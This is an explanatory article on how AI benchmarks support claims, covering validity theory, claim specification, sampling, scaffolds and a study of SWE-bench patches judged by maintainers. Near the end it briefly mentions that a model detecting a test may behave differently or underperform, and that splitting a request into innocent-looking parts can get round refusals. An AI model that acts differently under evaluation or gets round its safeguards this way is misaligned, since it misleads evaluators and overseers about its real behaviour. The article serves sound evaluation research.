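# Choosing What an AI Benchmark Measures: Direct Measurement, Proxy Tasks and Outcome Prediction

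## Three ways a benchmark score can support a claim

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results, used to measure and compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school math word problems. A language model gives a short answer to each problem, and a program marks the answer correct if it exactly matches the stored solution. The grader is the procedure that turns an output into a score. It can be an answer key, as here, or a software test, a human judge or another model.

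*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", which is much broader than what the scoring program checks.

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) observes that every evaluation ends in a table with a row for each system, a column for each task and a mark in each cell. The headline score is usually the average across a row. Developers use that average to decide on further training, and legislators use benchmarks too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of whether a model carries systemic risk, a classification that gives its developer extra legal duties.

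### Claims, criteria and constructs

A claim is the statement about an AI system that an evaluator wants the score to support, including the conditions under which the statement should hold. The claim is about a target property, such as skill at fixing software faults or a tendency to deceive. Some targets can be observed directly, such as a system's accuracy on the exercises in a particular linear algebra textbook, which anyone with the answers can score. Salaudeen and colleagues call this kind of target a criterion. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract target that nobody can observe directly, so an evaluator has to infer it from indicators.

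Their running example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They find it reasonable to conclude that the system can also do textbook exercises, because the techniques overlap. But the olympiad is weak evidence that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, because human reasoning also includes common sense and the ability to adapt. A claim needs stronger justification the further it goes beyond what was measured.

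### The three designs

Direct measurement means scoring a representative sample of the performance or behaviour that the claim is about. A proxy task is a different task, which the evaluator uses because she thinks performance on it reflects the target property. Outcome prediction uses the score to forecast a later or external result, based on an observed relation between the two. Proxy tasks and outcome prediction both depend on linking evidence, meaning evidence that the score tracks the target property or outcome. Direct measurement does not need linking evidence, but it does need a representative sample and correct grading.

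These designs differ in the claim a score is meant to support, not in the kind of dataset they use. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) makes much the same point about tests for people. In its example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something he does care about. When a test is a sample of the work itself, the behaviour in the test may be exactly what the tester wants to measure. A psychologist who has no definite criterion is interested in a trait underlying the performance. If the job were assembling wooden toys, the same block test would come close to being a work sample, although only what the employer wants to know would have changed. An evaluator of AI systems therefore has to start from the claim when she picks a design.

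### One score, three readings

Take an invented case. A benchmark contains 500 faults that users once reported in real open-source programs. For each fault the system receives the program's code and the report, and writes a change to the code. The grader then runs a set of software tests. The system passes on 300 faults, so its score is 60%. (SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark for coding systems, works in roughly this way.)

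Read literally, the score is a direct measurement showing that the system fixes 60% of faults like these, by the standard of these tests. This reading depends on the 500 faults representing some larger pool, but such a set may include only faults that somebody wrote a test for, which probably favours faults that are easy to define. It also depends on every change that passes the tests being a real repair, though a project's maintainers may still decline to merge it. Truong and Koyejo treat the system tested on SWE-bench as the combination of a model and its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model search, use tools and recover from errors. The scaffold contributes substantially to the result, so the 60% belongs to the pair, and the same model might score quite differently in another scaffold.

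An evaluator who uses the score as a proxy treats it as evidence that the system is good at software engineering, a construct that includes work the benchmark doesn't test, such as deciding what to build or interpreting a vague request. This assumes that skill at repair goes together with skill at the rest of the work. Among human programmers it often does, since they tend to learn these skills on the same job. Language models acquire their abilities differently, so the assumption needs separate evidence for them. Software engineering ability also has no percentage scale, so a proxy score of 60% usually shows at most that the system is probably better than one that scores 40%.

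A manager may care about neither reading and want to know whether the system will speed up her team. She can use the score as a predictor if scores have gone together with speed before. She would need records from teams that adopted earlier systems, with each system's score *s* and the change in working time *y* that followed. She could then fit a line, *y* = *a* + *bs*, and put in *s* = 60. Without such records she can't estimate *a* or *b*, so she can't use the 60% to predict anything about her team, however realistic the faults are. A forecast based on such records could be good even if the tasks were quite artificial. It does assume that the old relation holds for the new system and for her own programmers, who may use the saved time to check the system's code.

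One of these readings can be wrong while another holds. If the 500 faults were all easy ones, a direct claim about faults in general would be wrong, but the manager's line could still forecast well, provided the earlier systems had faced the same easy set. Many benchmarks also can't be read literally as measures of real work. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% made at least some use of constructed ones, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe. A claim about real work based on such constructed tasks needs evidence linking the two.

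### Reliability

Under any of the three readings, an evaluator needs to know whether the score is reliable, meaning that it would come out the same again. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as the consistency of scores across testing occasions, editions of a test, or raters. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) defines it more broadly as consistency over replications of a measurement procedure. For the fault benchmark, a replication could be a second run of the same system (whose output may vary between runs), a fresh set of 500 faults, or a second grader.

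Some of the variation is easy to calculate. If the faults are a random draw from a pool, the standard error of a proportion *p* on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 56% to 64%. The interval accounts for chance in which faults were drawn and in the single run, but not for errors in the tests. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 17.1% used random sampling, which the formula assumes.

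A reliable score can still be misleading. If the tests don't check a feature that a patch has broken, the score will be too high by the same amount on every run.

### Kinds of validity

Validity is about whether a score supports what people conclude from it. These are the main terms for discussing it, each with an example from the fault benchmark.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The degree to which the items cover the whole of the target and nothing else | Faults from web projects alone cover "repairing web code" better than "repairing software" |
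| Criterion validity | The degree to which a score agrees with an external standard | Systems with higher scores also get more repairs past expert reviewers |
| Concurrent validity | Criterion validity when the standard dates from about the same time as the score | The experts review the patches in the week of the test |
| Predictive validity | Criterion validity when the standard comes later | Scores in January agree with the number of repairs that still work in June |
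| Incremental validity | What a score adds to a prediction beyond information already available | The score improves a forecast of team speed that already uses the model's general capability |
| Construct validity | The degree to which a score reflects the abstract property that people say it reflects | High scores come from engineering skill and not from memory of the published fixes |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with other measures of the same construct | Systems that repair code well also do well on a test of program design |
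| Discriminant validity | Separation from measures of different constructs | The score does not simply rise and fall with results on a trivia quiz |
| External validity | The degree to which a result holds for other users, settings and times | The 60% holds up on a company's private code |
| Consequential validity | Whether the interpretation and use of a score have acceptable effects | Developers who chase the score do not neglect security |

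Direct measurement depends mostly on content validity, a proxy for a construct on construct validity, and a forecast on predictive validity. Incremental validity also matters a great deal to the manager, because if she already knows how capable a model is in general, she may learn nothing new about her team from the fault score.

### Where the ideas come from

Nearly all of this vocabulary comes from psychology. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what to investigate before publishing a test, and distinguished predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. Construct validity was new, and Cronbach and Meehl, who both sat on the committee, set out to explain it.

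They thought that no available criterion for a quality such as anxiety was good enough to check a test against, so they proposed checking the test and the theory together. A construct gets its meaning from what they called a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe. They imagined a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure and a description of the experiment are enough for predicting sweating, but they are weak evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition. The ambition theory looks poor once they add that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims.

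They also showed how to put rough bounds on the share of a score that is due to the construct. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 0.60², or 36%, is a lower bound on the relevant share, though a tentative one because the two might overlap in something else. The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%. That is a wide range, but they thought the proper goal was to estimate the degree of validity rather than simply declare that the test "is valid".

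AI benchmarks rarely have such a network behind them. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, and nearly half of these definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues found evidence for construct validity in 53.4% of the articles, but by a loose standard that included cases where authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

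Forty years after Cronbach and Meehl, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that dividing validity into separate kinds had fragmented the concept. He defined validity as a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the way people interpret a test score and act on it, not as a property of the test itself. A statement that a benchmark is valid is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the claim that the score is meant to support.

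Messick named two general ways an interpretation can go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow, as when fault repair stands in for all of software engineering. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something extraneous affects the scores. Hard reading passages in a test of subject knowledge lower poor readers' scores, and strict output formats, which Bean and colleagues found in 21.1% of benchmarks, can lower language models' scores. Familiar material can raise scores, as when a model's training data included the published fixes. Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on how the score is used. Messick notes that reading difficulty belongs in the test if the job being predicted also requires reading. Similarly, format errors distort a claim about reasoning but are relevant to a company whose software rejects any answer in the wrong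 format.

The testing profession's official position is close to Messick's. The American Psychological Association and two education bodies, AERA (the American Educational Research Association) and NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education), have published joint standards for testing in the United States since 1966. The 2014 edition, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, defines validity as how well theory and evidence support the way people interpret test scores for a given use. AERA and NCME have been consulting their members on a revision. Shepard (2016) defends the 2014 definition because it combines interpretation and use, so researchers have to show that a test is adequate for a specific purpose. Salaudeen and colleagues adopt the definition for AI but treat the kinds of validity separately, which is probably more practical for an evaluator who has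 to decide what evidence to collect.

### Borsboom's dissent

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject this way of thinking in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test results. Their definition doesn't refer to how scores are interpreted or used, or to correlations with other tests. They treat how to find out whether the two conditions hold as a separate question.

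The disagreement matters most when the target is a construct. Suppose scores on the fault benchmark correlate strongly with scores on tests of code review and program design. Cronbach and Meehl would count this as evidence for a common construct if the theory predicted it. But larger models with more training tend to do better at nearly everything, so the scores could rise together even if each test drew on a different ability. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study the processes through which the attribute affects the score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. For the fault benchmark, that means examining whether the system traced each fault to its cause and worked out a repair, or reproduced fixes it had seen in training.

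A benchmark can measure an attribute in Borsboom's sense only if the attribute exists. "Software engineering ability" may be a single attribute on which systems differ, or it may be a label for a dozen skills that happen to improve together. If it is only a label, no benchmark can measure it in this sense, and an evaluator would do better to report each skill separately.

The objection does not apply to outcome prediction, because a manager with good records doesn't need to believe that the score measures anything. It mostly doesn't apply to direct measurement either, since nobody doubts that repairs exist. Even on proxies, the camps differ less in practice than in philosophy. Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind people's answers possibly gave the most illuminating evidence of all. But his scheme treats it as one source among several, and an evaluator could make a respectable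 case without it. In Borsboom's view, someone who supports a proxy with correlations alone has shown that it predicts, but still has to show that it measures something.

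## Stating the claim and choosing the design

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) for outside testers. It advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, then define what they want to measure, and only then survey the available benchmarks. An evaluator who picks a benchmark first will probably end up making whatever claim its score supports.

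### Writing the claim

A usable claim specifies the system, its users, the conditions and the comparison. "This system is good at reviewing contracts" leaves out most of what a buyer would need to check it. A usable version would be that the model, given the firm's standard instructions and its library of approved clauses, finds at least as many risky clauses in English-language supply contracts as a second-year lawyer does, and that a senior lawyer reads its output afterwards. The claim includes the senior lawyer because otherwise nobody would catch the false alarms.

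The comparison also requires choosing a metric. Suppose a batch of contracts contains 1,000 clauses, of which 50 are risky. A system that flags nothing is right about the other 950, so its accuracy is 95%. A second system flags 60 clauses, 45 of them correctly. With 15 false flags and 5 missed clauses, its accuracy is 98%, only slightly higher. But it has found 90% of the risky clauses (its recall), and 75% of its flags are right (its precision). The International Network gives a similar example from hiring, where one employer wants high recall to avoid missing strong candidates and another wants high precision to filter out weak ones. A law firm that mainly fears missing a liability clause should specify recall in its claim before it sees any scores.

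People often skip this step. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel, who co-wrote *Measurement to Meaning*, discusses the 87% that Anthropic reported for its model Claude Opus 4.5 on GPQA. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic presented the score as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. One user might take it to mean that the model can write her research paper, and another that it can help with his high school homework. The score doesn't establish the homework claim, even though the questions are much harder than homework. A student needs an explanation he can follow, and a model can pick the right option without being able to give one.

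Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers based on the same research, reduces the check to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? By this standard, accurate arithmetic is decent evidence that a model can work as a calculator but very poor evidence that it is intelligent.

### Defining the concept before choosing items

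A complete claim may still contain a loose word, such as "risky" or "reasoning". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should turn such a word into a defined concept before they build a test. They adapt a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, which has four levels:

- The background concept is everything that people mean by the word.
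- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which connects the word to things an observer could see.
- The measurement instruments are the annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules that put the definition into practice.
- The measurements are the numbers that come out.

Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". An evaluator might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. She would then look in fields like social psychology for patterns that researchers regard as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a count of how often it occurs in an output. The output's score is the sum of these counts. She waits until she has defined the score to decide who will do the counting and to write their guidelines.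 She also has to say which outputs she wants to draw conclusions about and how she will sample them.

Working in this order separates mistakes in the definition from mistakes in the instrument. Members of the chosen groups might object that the definition leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". Better annotators would not fix that, because they would still be applying the same definition. A bug that drops one pattern from the total is a mistake in the instrument, and a programmer can fix it without changing the definition. Summing the counts is also open to argument, since three mild comparisons with objects outscore one comparison with a disease. People outside machine learning can dispute that rule when it is stated in plain language, but few would find it in the scoring code.

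Developers often go straight from the name of a concept to a dataset without defining the concept precisely. Wallach and colleagues criticize StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of stereotyping, for starting from broad definitions and leaving crowdworkers to interpret them. One worker may count a factually true generalization about a group as a stereotype while another does not. Measurements of regurgitation, a model's reproduction of its training data, have similar gaps. Developers have to decide whether a match must be 30 or 50 tokens (word fragments) long, and whether a translation counts. These choices could probably change the reported rate considerably, even if the model stayed the same.

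### How the gap sets the evidence

Once an evaluator has defined her target, she can tell whether it is a criterion or a construct, which is the first question in Salaudeen and colleagues' framework. They then ask whether the claim is about the same thing she measured, and whether the measurement supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct. The answers show how far the claim goes beyond the measurement, and therefore which kinds of evidence the claim needs.

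In their olympiad example, suppose the system solves 15 of 20 problems. The score could support claims at several distances:

- The system can solve olympiad problems. Here the evaluator has measured the target itself. She needs to show that the 20 problems cover the olympiad's range (content validity) and that the result holds in the other settings she has in mind (external validity).
- The system can solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook. This is a different criterion, so she also needs criterion validity, for instance data showing that systems with higher olympiad scores do better on the textbook. Without such data she could argue that olympiad success shows mathematical reasoning and that mathematical reasoning leads to success on the exercises, but then she has to defend both steps.
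- The system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. This target is a construct. She needs evidence that the problems reflect the parts of mathematical reasoning, that the score agrees with other measures of it, and that the score does not simply track memory or verbal fluency.

Support for a claim can weaken quickly when the argument has several steps. Salaudeen and colleagues consider someone who uses a high GPQA score to argue that a model will diagnose patients accurately. The argument goes from GPQA to scientific reasoning, then to medical reasoning, then to diagnosis. Suppose, for illustration, that each neighbouring pair correlates at 0.8 and that GPQA scores are related to diagnostic accuracy only through these steps. The two would then correlate at 0.8³, or about 0.51, and GPQA scores would account for only about 26% of the variation in diagnostic accuracy. An evaluator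 who can compare GPQA scores with actual diagnoses should do that instead, because it avoids having to assume how strong each of the three relations is.

Salaudeen and colleagues' framework also allows an evaluator to start from an existing score and look for claims that it can support, whereas Wallach and colleagues start from the concept. If olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, she can use them to make that prediction even if nobody agrees on what mathematical reasoning is. This is a sensible concession, since nobody can build a new benchmark for every claim. It works less well when a law or a customer has already fixed the claim, because an existing score may not support that claim.

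The evidence a claim needs also depends on the stakes. Salaudeen and colleagues want stringent conditions and independent replication for a claim about medical triage, but would accept less for a claim about solving puzzle games.

### Questions that settle the design

Four questions, taken in order, usually settle the design.

1. Is the target a criterion or a construct? A criterion favours direct measurement. A construct calls for proxy tasks, and usually for more than one, since a single task rarely covers it. It is worth asking at this point whether the decision really depends on the construct, because a buyer who asks about "reasoning" often has a particular job in mind.
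2. Can the evaluator observe the criterion safely, lawfully, affordably and before the decision is due? She can't let people try to make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Privacy law may keep her from patients' records, and five-year survival comes too late for a decision due next month. If the answer is no, she needs a proxy, or a forecast if the records for one exist. Sometimes a narrower claim is enough to avoid the problem, for example one about published contracts instead of confidential ones.
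3. Does the claim concern the model alone or people using it? People leave out relevant facts and ignore good advice. If the claim is about them, direct measurement means watching people work with the system and, if the claim is that it helps them, comparing them with people who lack it. A test of the model alone is then only a proxy, even if its questions came from real users.
4. Do outcome data exist for earlier systems? Records that pair scores with later results favour outcome prediction, provided they cover enough systems. Two systems are useless for checking the relation, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

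The answer to the last question is often no. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists as an open research question how well evaluations before deployment predict a system's functionality, risks and impacts afterwards.

The International Network wants evaluators to record a similar choice by documenting whether each candidate benchmark measures the construct directly, is conceptually related to the objective or predicts outcomes of interest. ("Construct" here includes observable things, such as skill at answering graduate-level science questions.) For direct measures, evaluators should consider how well the items cover the relevant tasks and whether the format matches the intended use. For related measures, they should base their argument on use cases, subject expertise and threat models, which are accounts of how someone could cause harm with the system. The Network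 gives no corresponding advice for benchmarks that predict outcomes, although these arguably need the most data.

Cost can distort the choice of design. The International Network warns that automating grading favours whatever a machine can score easily, so evaluators may start using proxies without meaning to. It recommends making automation an explicit design decision and checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, also acknowledges that such evaluations can't meet every objective, but describes them as particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

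Using two designs is often better than using one. A company that releases a new version every month can't run a user trial each time, but it can run a cheap benchmark on every version and a user trial once a year. The trial shows whether the benchmark still tracks what users achieve. An evaluator also needs two designs when a claim covers both the present and the future. She might measure the quality of an AI tutor's explanations directly and use past results to forecast how pupils will do in next year's exam.

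### How the conditions change with the inference

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the link between evidence and claim as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurements M of a set of models F, together with some assumptions A, imply the inference I. An evaluator first states the inference, then lists the conditions that would make it valid and gathers evidence for and against each one. She then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports, repeating these steps if necessary. They regard this as a way to establish validity that is compatible with Borsboom's account of what validity is.

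They describe five inferences, and the conditions mostly accumulate from one to the next.

| Inference | What the evaluator concludes | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The score holds for new items from the same source | The model is independent of the test items; the items are a random sample and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It holds on other benchmarks for the task | Results are stable across datasets and related problems, and informative about other metrics |
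| Conceptualization | It holds for the task as people understand it | The problem, the data and the metric all fit the concept |
| Predictability | The best score shows the limit of what anyone could achieve | The models are diverse, the data are plentiful and the relevant features are present |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a given way | The decision rule reflects what is at stake, is fair across groups and has no harmful side effects |

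Their main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and computer vision researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. The generalization step is fairly well supported. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Extrapolation to other image datasets also works for rankings, but absolute scores drop a lot even after small changes.

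ImageNet's conceptualization is weaker. About 20% of the images have more than one plausible label, yet each has only one official label. The usual metric allows a program five guesses per image and counts the answer as correct if any of them matches the official label. A program that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer is therefore counted as correct. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models classify images better, but that its error rates should not be read as error rates for image classification in general.

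Low scores need just as much care. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades and hardship at home, from surveys of 4,242 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a layoff. These scores may reflect the limits of the data. There were 12,942 features, about three for every family, and later interviews with 40 of the families turned up influences that the survey had missed, such as a child's support from people outside the immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, not that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger because a model scored badly has a similar problem,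 since the cause may be a weak prompt or missing tools.

They add two requirements for abstract capabilities of language models. The evaluator needs a theory that explains the construct and how it relates to other constructs, and the test data have to represent the observable attributes that the theory links to the construct. They admit that decades of research on human cognition show how hard these requirements are to meet.

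### What 445 benchmarks documented

The review by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of how often developers take these steps. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut them further to 522. The 29 expert reviewers then excluded more by hand and coded the remaining 445 with a detailed questionnaire. Each of 46 papers was coded by two people, whose agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so small differences in the figures mean little. The counts in the appendix sometimes add up to slightly more than 445.

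| What the reviewers looked for | Count |
|---|---|
| An explicit definition of the target | 348 yes, 99 no |
| A target that is a general capability | 321, against 118 specific applications |
| Any evidence or argument for construct validity | 53.4% of papers, or roughly 240 |
| A comparison with results on similar benchmarks | 160 |
| A human baseline | 146 |
| A comparison with results from a more realistic setting | 23, plus 119 benchmarks that were realistic themselves |

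Most of these benchmarks had a definition, but few developers tested the link between the benchmark and anything outside it. A claim about real use requires evidence of that link, and the 23 comparisons with a more realistic setting, about one benchmark in 20, come closest to providing it. Comparisons with similar benchmarks are more common, but two benchmarks can agree because they share a flaw. The definitions are also less settled than the first row of the table suggests, since the appendix counts 225 as contested and 203 as widely agreed.

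The reviewers found that the claims in 435 papers stayed within the scope of the papers' own definitions and only 18 went beyond it. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because loose definitions make it easy to stay within scope. It may also mean that much of the overstatement happens later, when other people cite the scores. According to Reuel, GPQA's stated goal was to study scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems on questions they find hard to check. Developers turned its score into a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Bean and colleagues looked only at conference papers, so benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review may show a different pattern.

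### Four claims worked through

The thresholds in these examples are invented.

| Claim, written out | Target | Can an evaluator observe it? | Design | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract review: the system finds at least 90% of the risky clauses in a firm's supply contracts | Criterion; model alone | Yes, with clients' consent and paid lawyers | Direct measurement | A random sample of contracts; a written definition of "risky"; agreement between lawyers |
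| Reasoning ability: the model works out unfamiliar problems better than its predecessor does | Construct; model alone | No | Several proxy tasks | A theory of reasoning; agreement across tasks; signs that memory does not explain the scores |
| Medical advice: members of the public who consult the system choose a safe next step more often than people with their usual sources | Criterion; people using the system | Yes with invented cases; real emergencies raise safety and ethical problems | A trial with users, plus outcome prediction for effects on health | Random assignment; a link between choices in invented cases and in real illness |
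| Refusal: the released system declines at least 99% of requests of listed harmful kinds and answers at least 95% of harmless requests that resemble them | Criterion; model with its safeguards | Yes, because testers read the replies without acting on them | Direct measurement, with proxy tasks for future attacks | Coverage of languages, phrasings and known attacks; a grader checked against people |

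The contract claim is the simplest, but its threshold could be unreasonable. If one senior lawyer finds only 80% of the clauses that another flags, a system required to find 90% must match the second lawyer more closely than her colleague does. The firm should measure agreement between its lawyers before it sets the figure. If they disagree a lot, it is probably better to list the types of clause that count as risky, which is the kind of definition Wallach and colleagues have in mind.

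When a claim is about reasoning, the evaluator should first find out who wants to know. A company choosing a model for its accounts department can replace the claim with one about how well the model handles the company's own accounts, which it can measure directly. A scientist studying how models work can't make that substitution, so she needs tasks on which different theories of reasoning predict different results. For example, she could change the details of familiar problems, and a model that relies on memory should then do much worse than on the originals.

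The medical claim needs a definition of "safe" that counts unnecessary hospital visits as well as missed emergencies. Advice that sends everyone to hospital would avoid missed emergencies, but it would waste patients' time and fill the wards. Exam questions for doctors are a poor substitute for the trial because they supply the relevant symptoms, while a worried person may not know which ones to mention.

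The refusal claim has two halves because a system that declined everything would score 100% on the first. Even if both halves hold, they show only how the system responds to requests like those in the sample. Someone might still get harmful help by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently outside it. A claim that the system can't contribute to serious harm would need further evidence, including evidence of what people could do with its answers.

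## Measuring a capability directly

If the law firm tests its contract-review system on a sample of its own contracts, the score holds only for the kinds of contract in the sample, the test conditions and the standard its lawyers applied. A benchmark made from real work can look realistic even if its sample, conditions or standard is inadequate.

### Defining and sampling the tasks

The evaluator starts with the population, meaning all the tasks the claim covers. For the law firm, this might be every English-language supply contract it reviewed in the past two years. She can draw a random sample from a full list of these tasks. If some kinds of task are rare, she can group the tasks by kind, sample each group separately and weight each group's results by its share of the population.

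Suppose that 70% of the faults in a software company's log are small, 25% are medium and 5% are large. An evaluator tests a system on 100 faults of each size, and it repairs 90 small, 60 medium and 20 large ones. The plain average is 57%. The weighted average is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 79%, which estimates the share of the company's faults that the system would repair. If the company cares about working hours instead, the evaluator should weight each size by the total hours spent on it, which would probably lower the result, since large faults take longer.

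SWE-bench isn't based on a list like this. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each problem comes from a resolved issue (a fault report or a request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed by three software engineers, kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The screening made the test fairer but less like ordinary work, where developers also deal with vague reports and with faults that nobody has managed to fix.

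In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) sampled from a much wider population. They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and dropped those that didn't suit a standardized test. They excluded local photography because it needs physical presence, search-engine optimization because its results take time to appear, and back-end programming because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on a web page. They also left out work that requires talking to a client or being part of a team. They collected past projects from the 43 remaining categories and a few other sources, mostly by buying them from the freelancers who had done the work. After further checks, 240 projects in 23 categories remained.

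The median project had taken its freelancer 11.5 hours, and Mazeika and colleagues found that completion times matched those of a random sample of Upwork jobs. This check is useful but covers only completion time. Freelancers presumably sold work they were proud of and free to share, so the projects could still differ from typical jobs in other ways.

### Reproducing the working conditions

Evaluators often have to give up some realism to keep a test fair. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup in which the model works in a bare Linux environment, with tools for running commands and editing files but no internet access. Epoch also deletes all project history from after the issue, because it contains the human solution. A programmer would normally have internet access, but she couldn't look up the solution to a new issue, so the restriction seems reasonable.

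When Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, the same models performed significantly better. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects through a command line and 0.8% through a graphical interface. Evaluators making a claim about a product should use the scaffold that customers will get. If the claim is about the most a model can do, they should try several scaffolds, preferably choosing the best one on separate tasks so that a lucky result doesn't inflate the score. Such a claim also assumes that the model performs as well as it can, which may not be true if it detects that it is being tested.

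Technical issues can also change the sample. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its machines. In the worst case, a model that solved the other 484 and would have failed all 16 would get a score 3.2 points too high. The real effect is probably much smaller, since models had solved 11 of the 16 in other people's runs. But OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, so a difference of a point or so between published scores may not reflect a difference in capability.

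### When the grader is a proxy

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real software projects but grades the repairs with software tests. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair. Others pass beforehand and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the repair hasn't broken anything they cover. In a real project, a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code, reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it. Passing the tests is therefore a proxy for writing repairs that a maintainer would merge.

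In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a study of how far the two standards differ. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a change. They decided whether they would merge each one and gave a reason if not.

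METR also mixed in 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. An agent that wrote equally good code would therefore also score about 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets 34/68, or 50%, which means that maintainers accept its work half as often as the human work. The automated scores need no such correction, because the human changes all pass the tests.

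After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even allowing for noise in their judgements, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes had bugs or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 issues and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more changes from Opus than from Sonnet. Many of Opus's extra passes were working code of poor quality.

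The adjusted score is imprecise because the baseline comes from only 47 human changes. The baseline's 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers reject good AI code for reasons of taste as often as they reject good human code. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met roughly that standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their automated scores, so fussiness over finishing touches doesn't fully explain the gap.

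METR interprets the gap cautiously because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise a change after the maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human changes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results may not apply to current systems.

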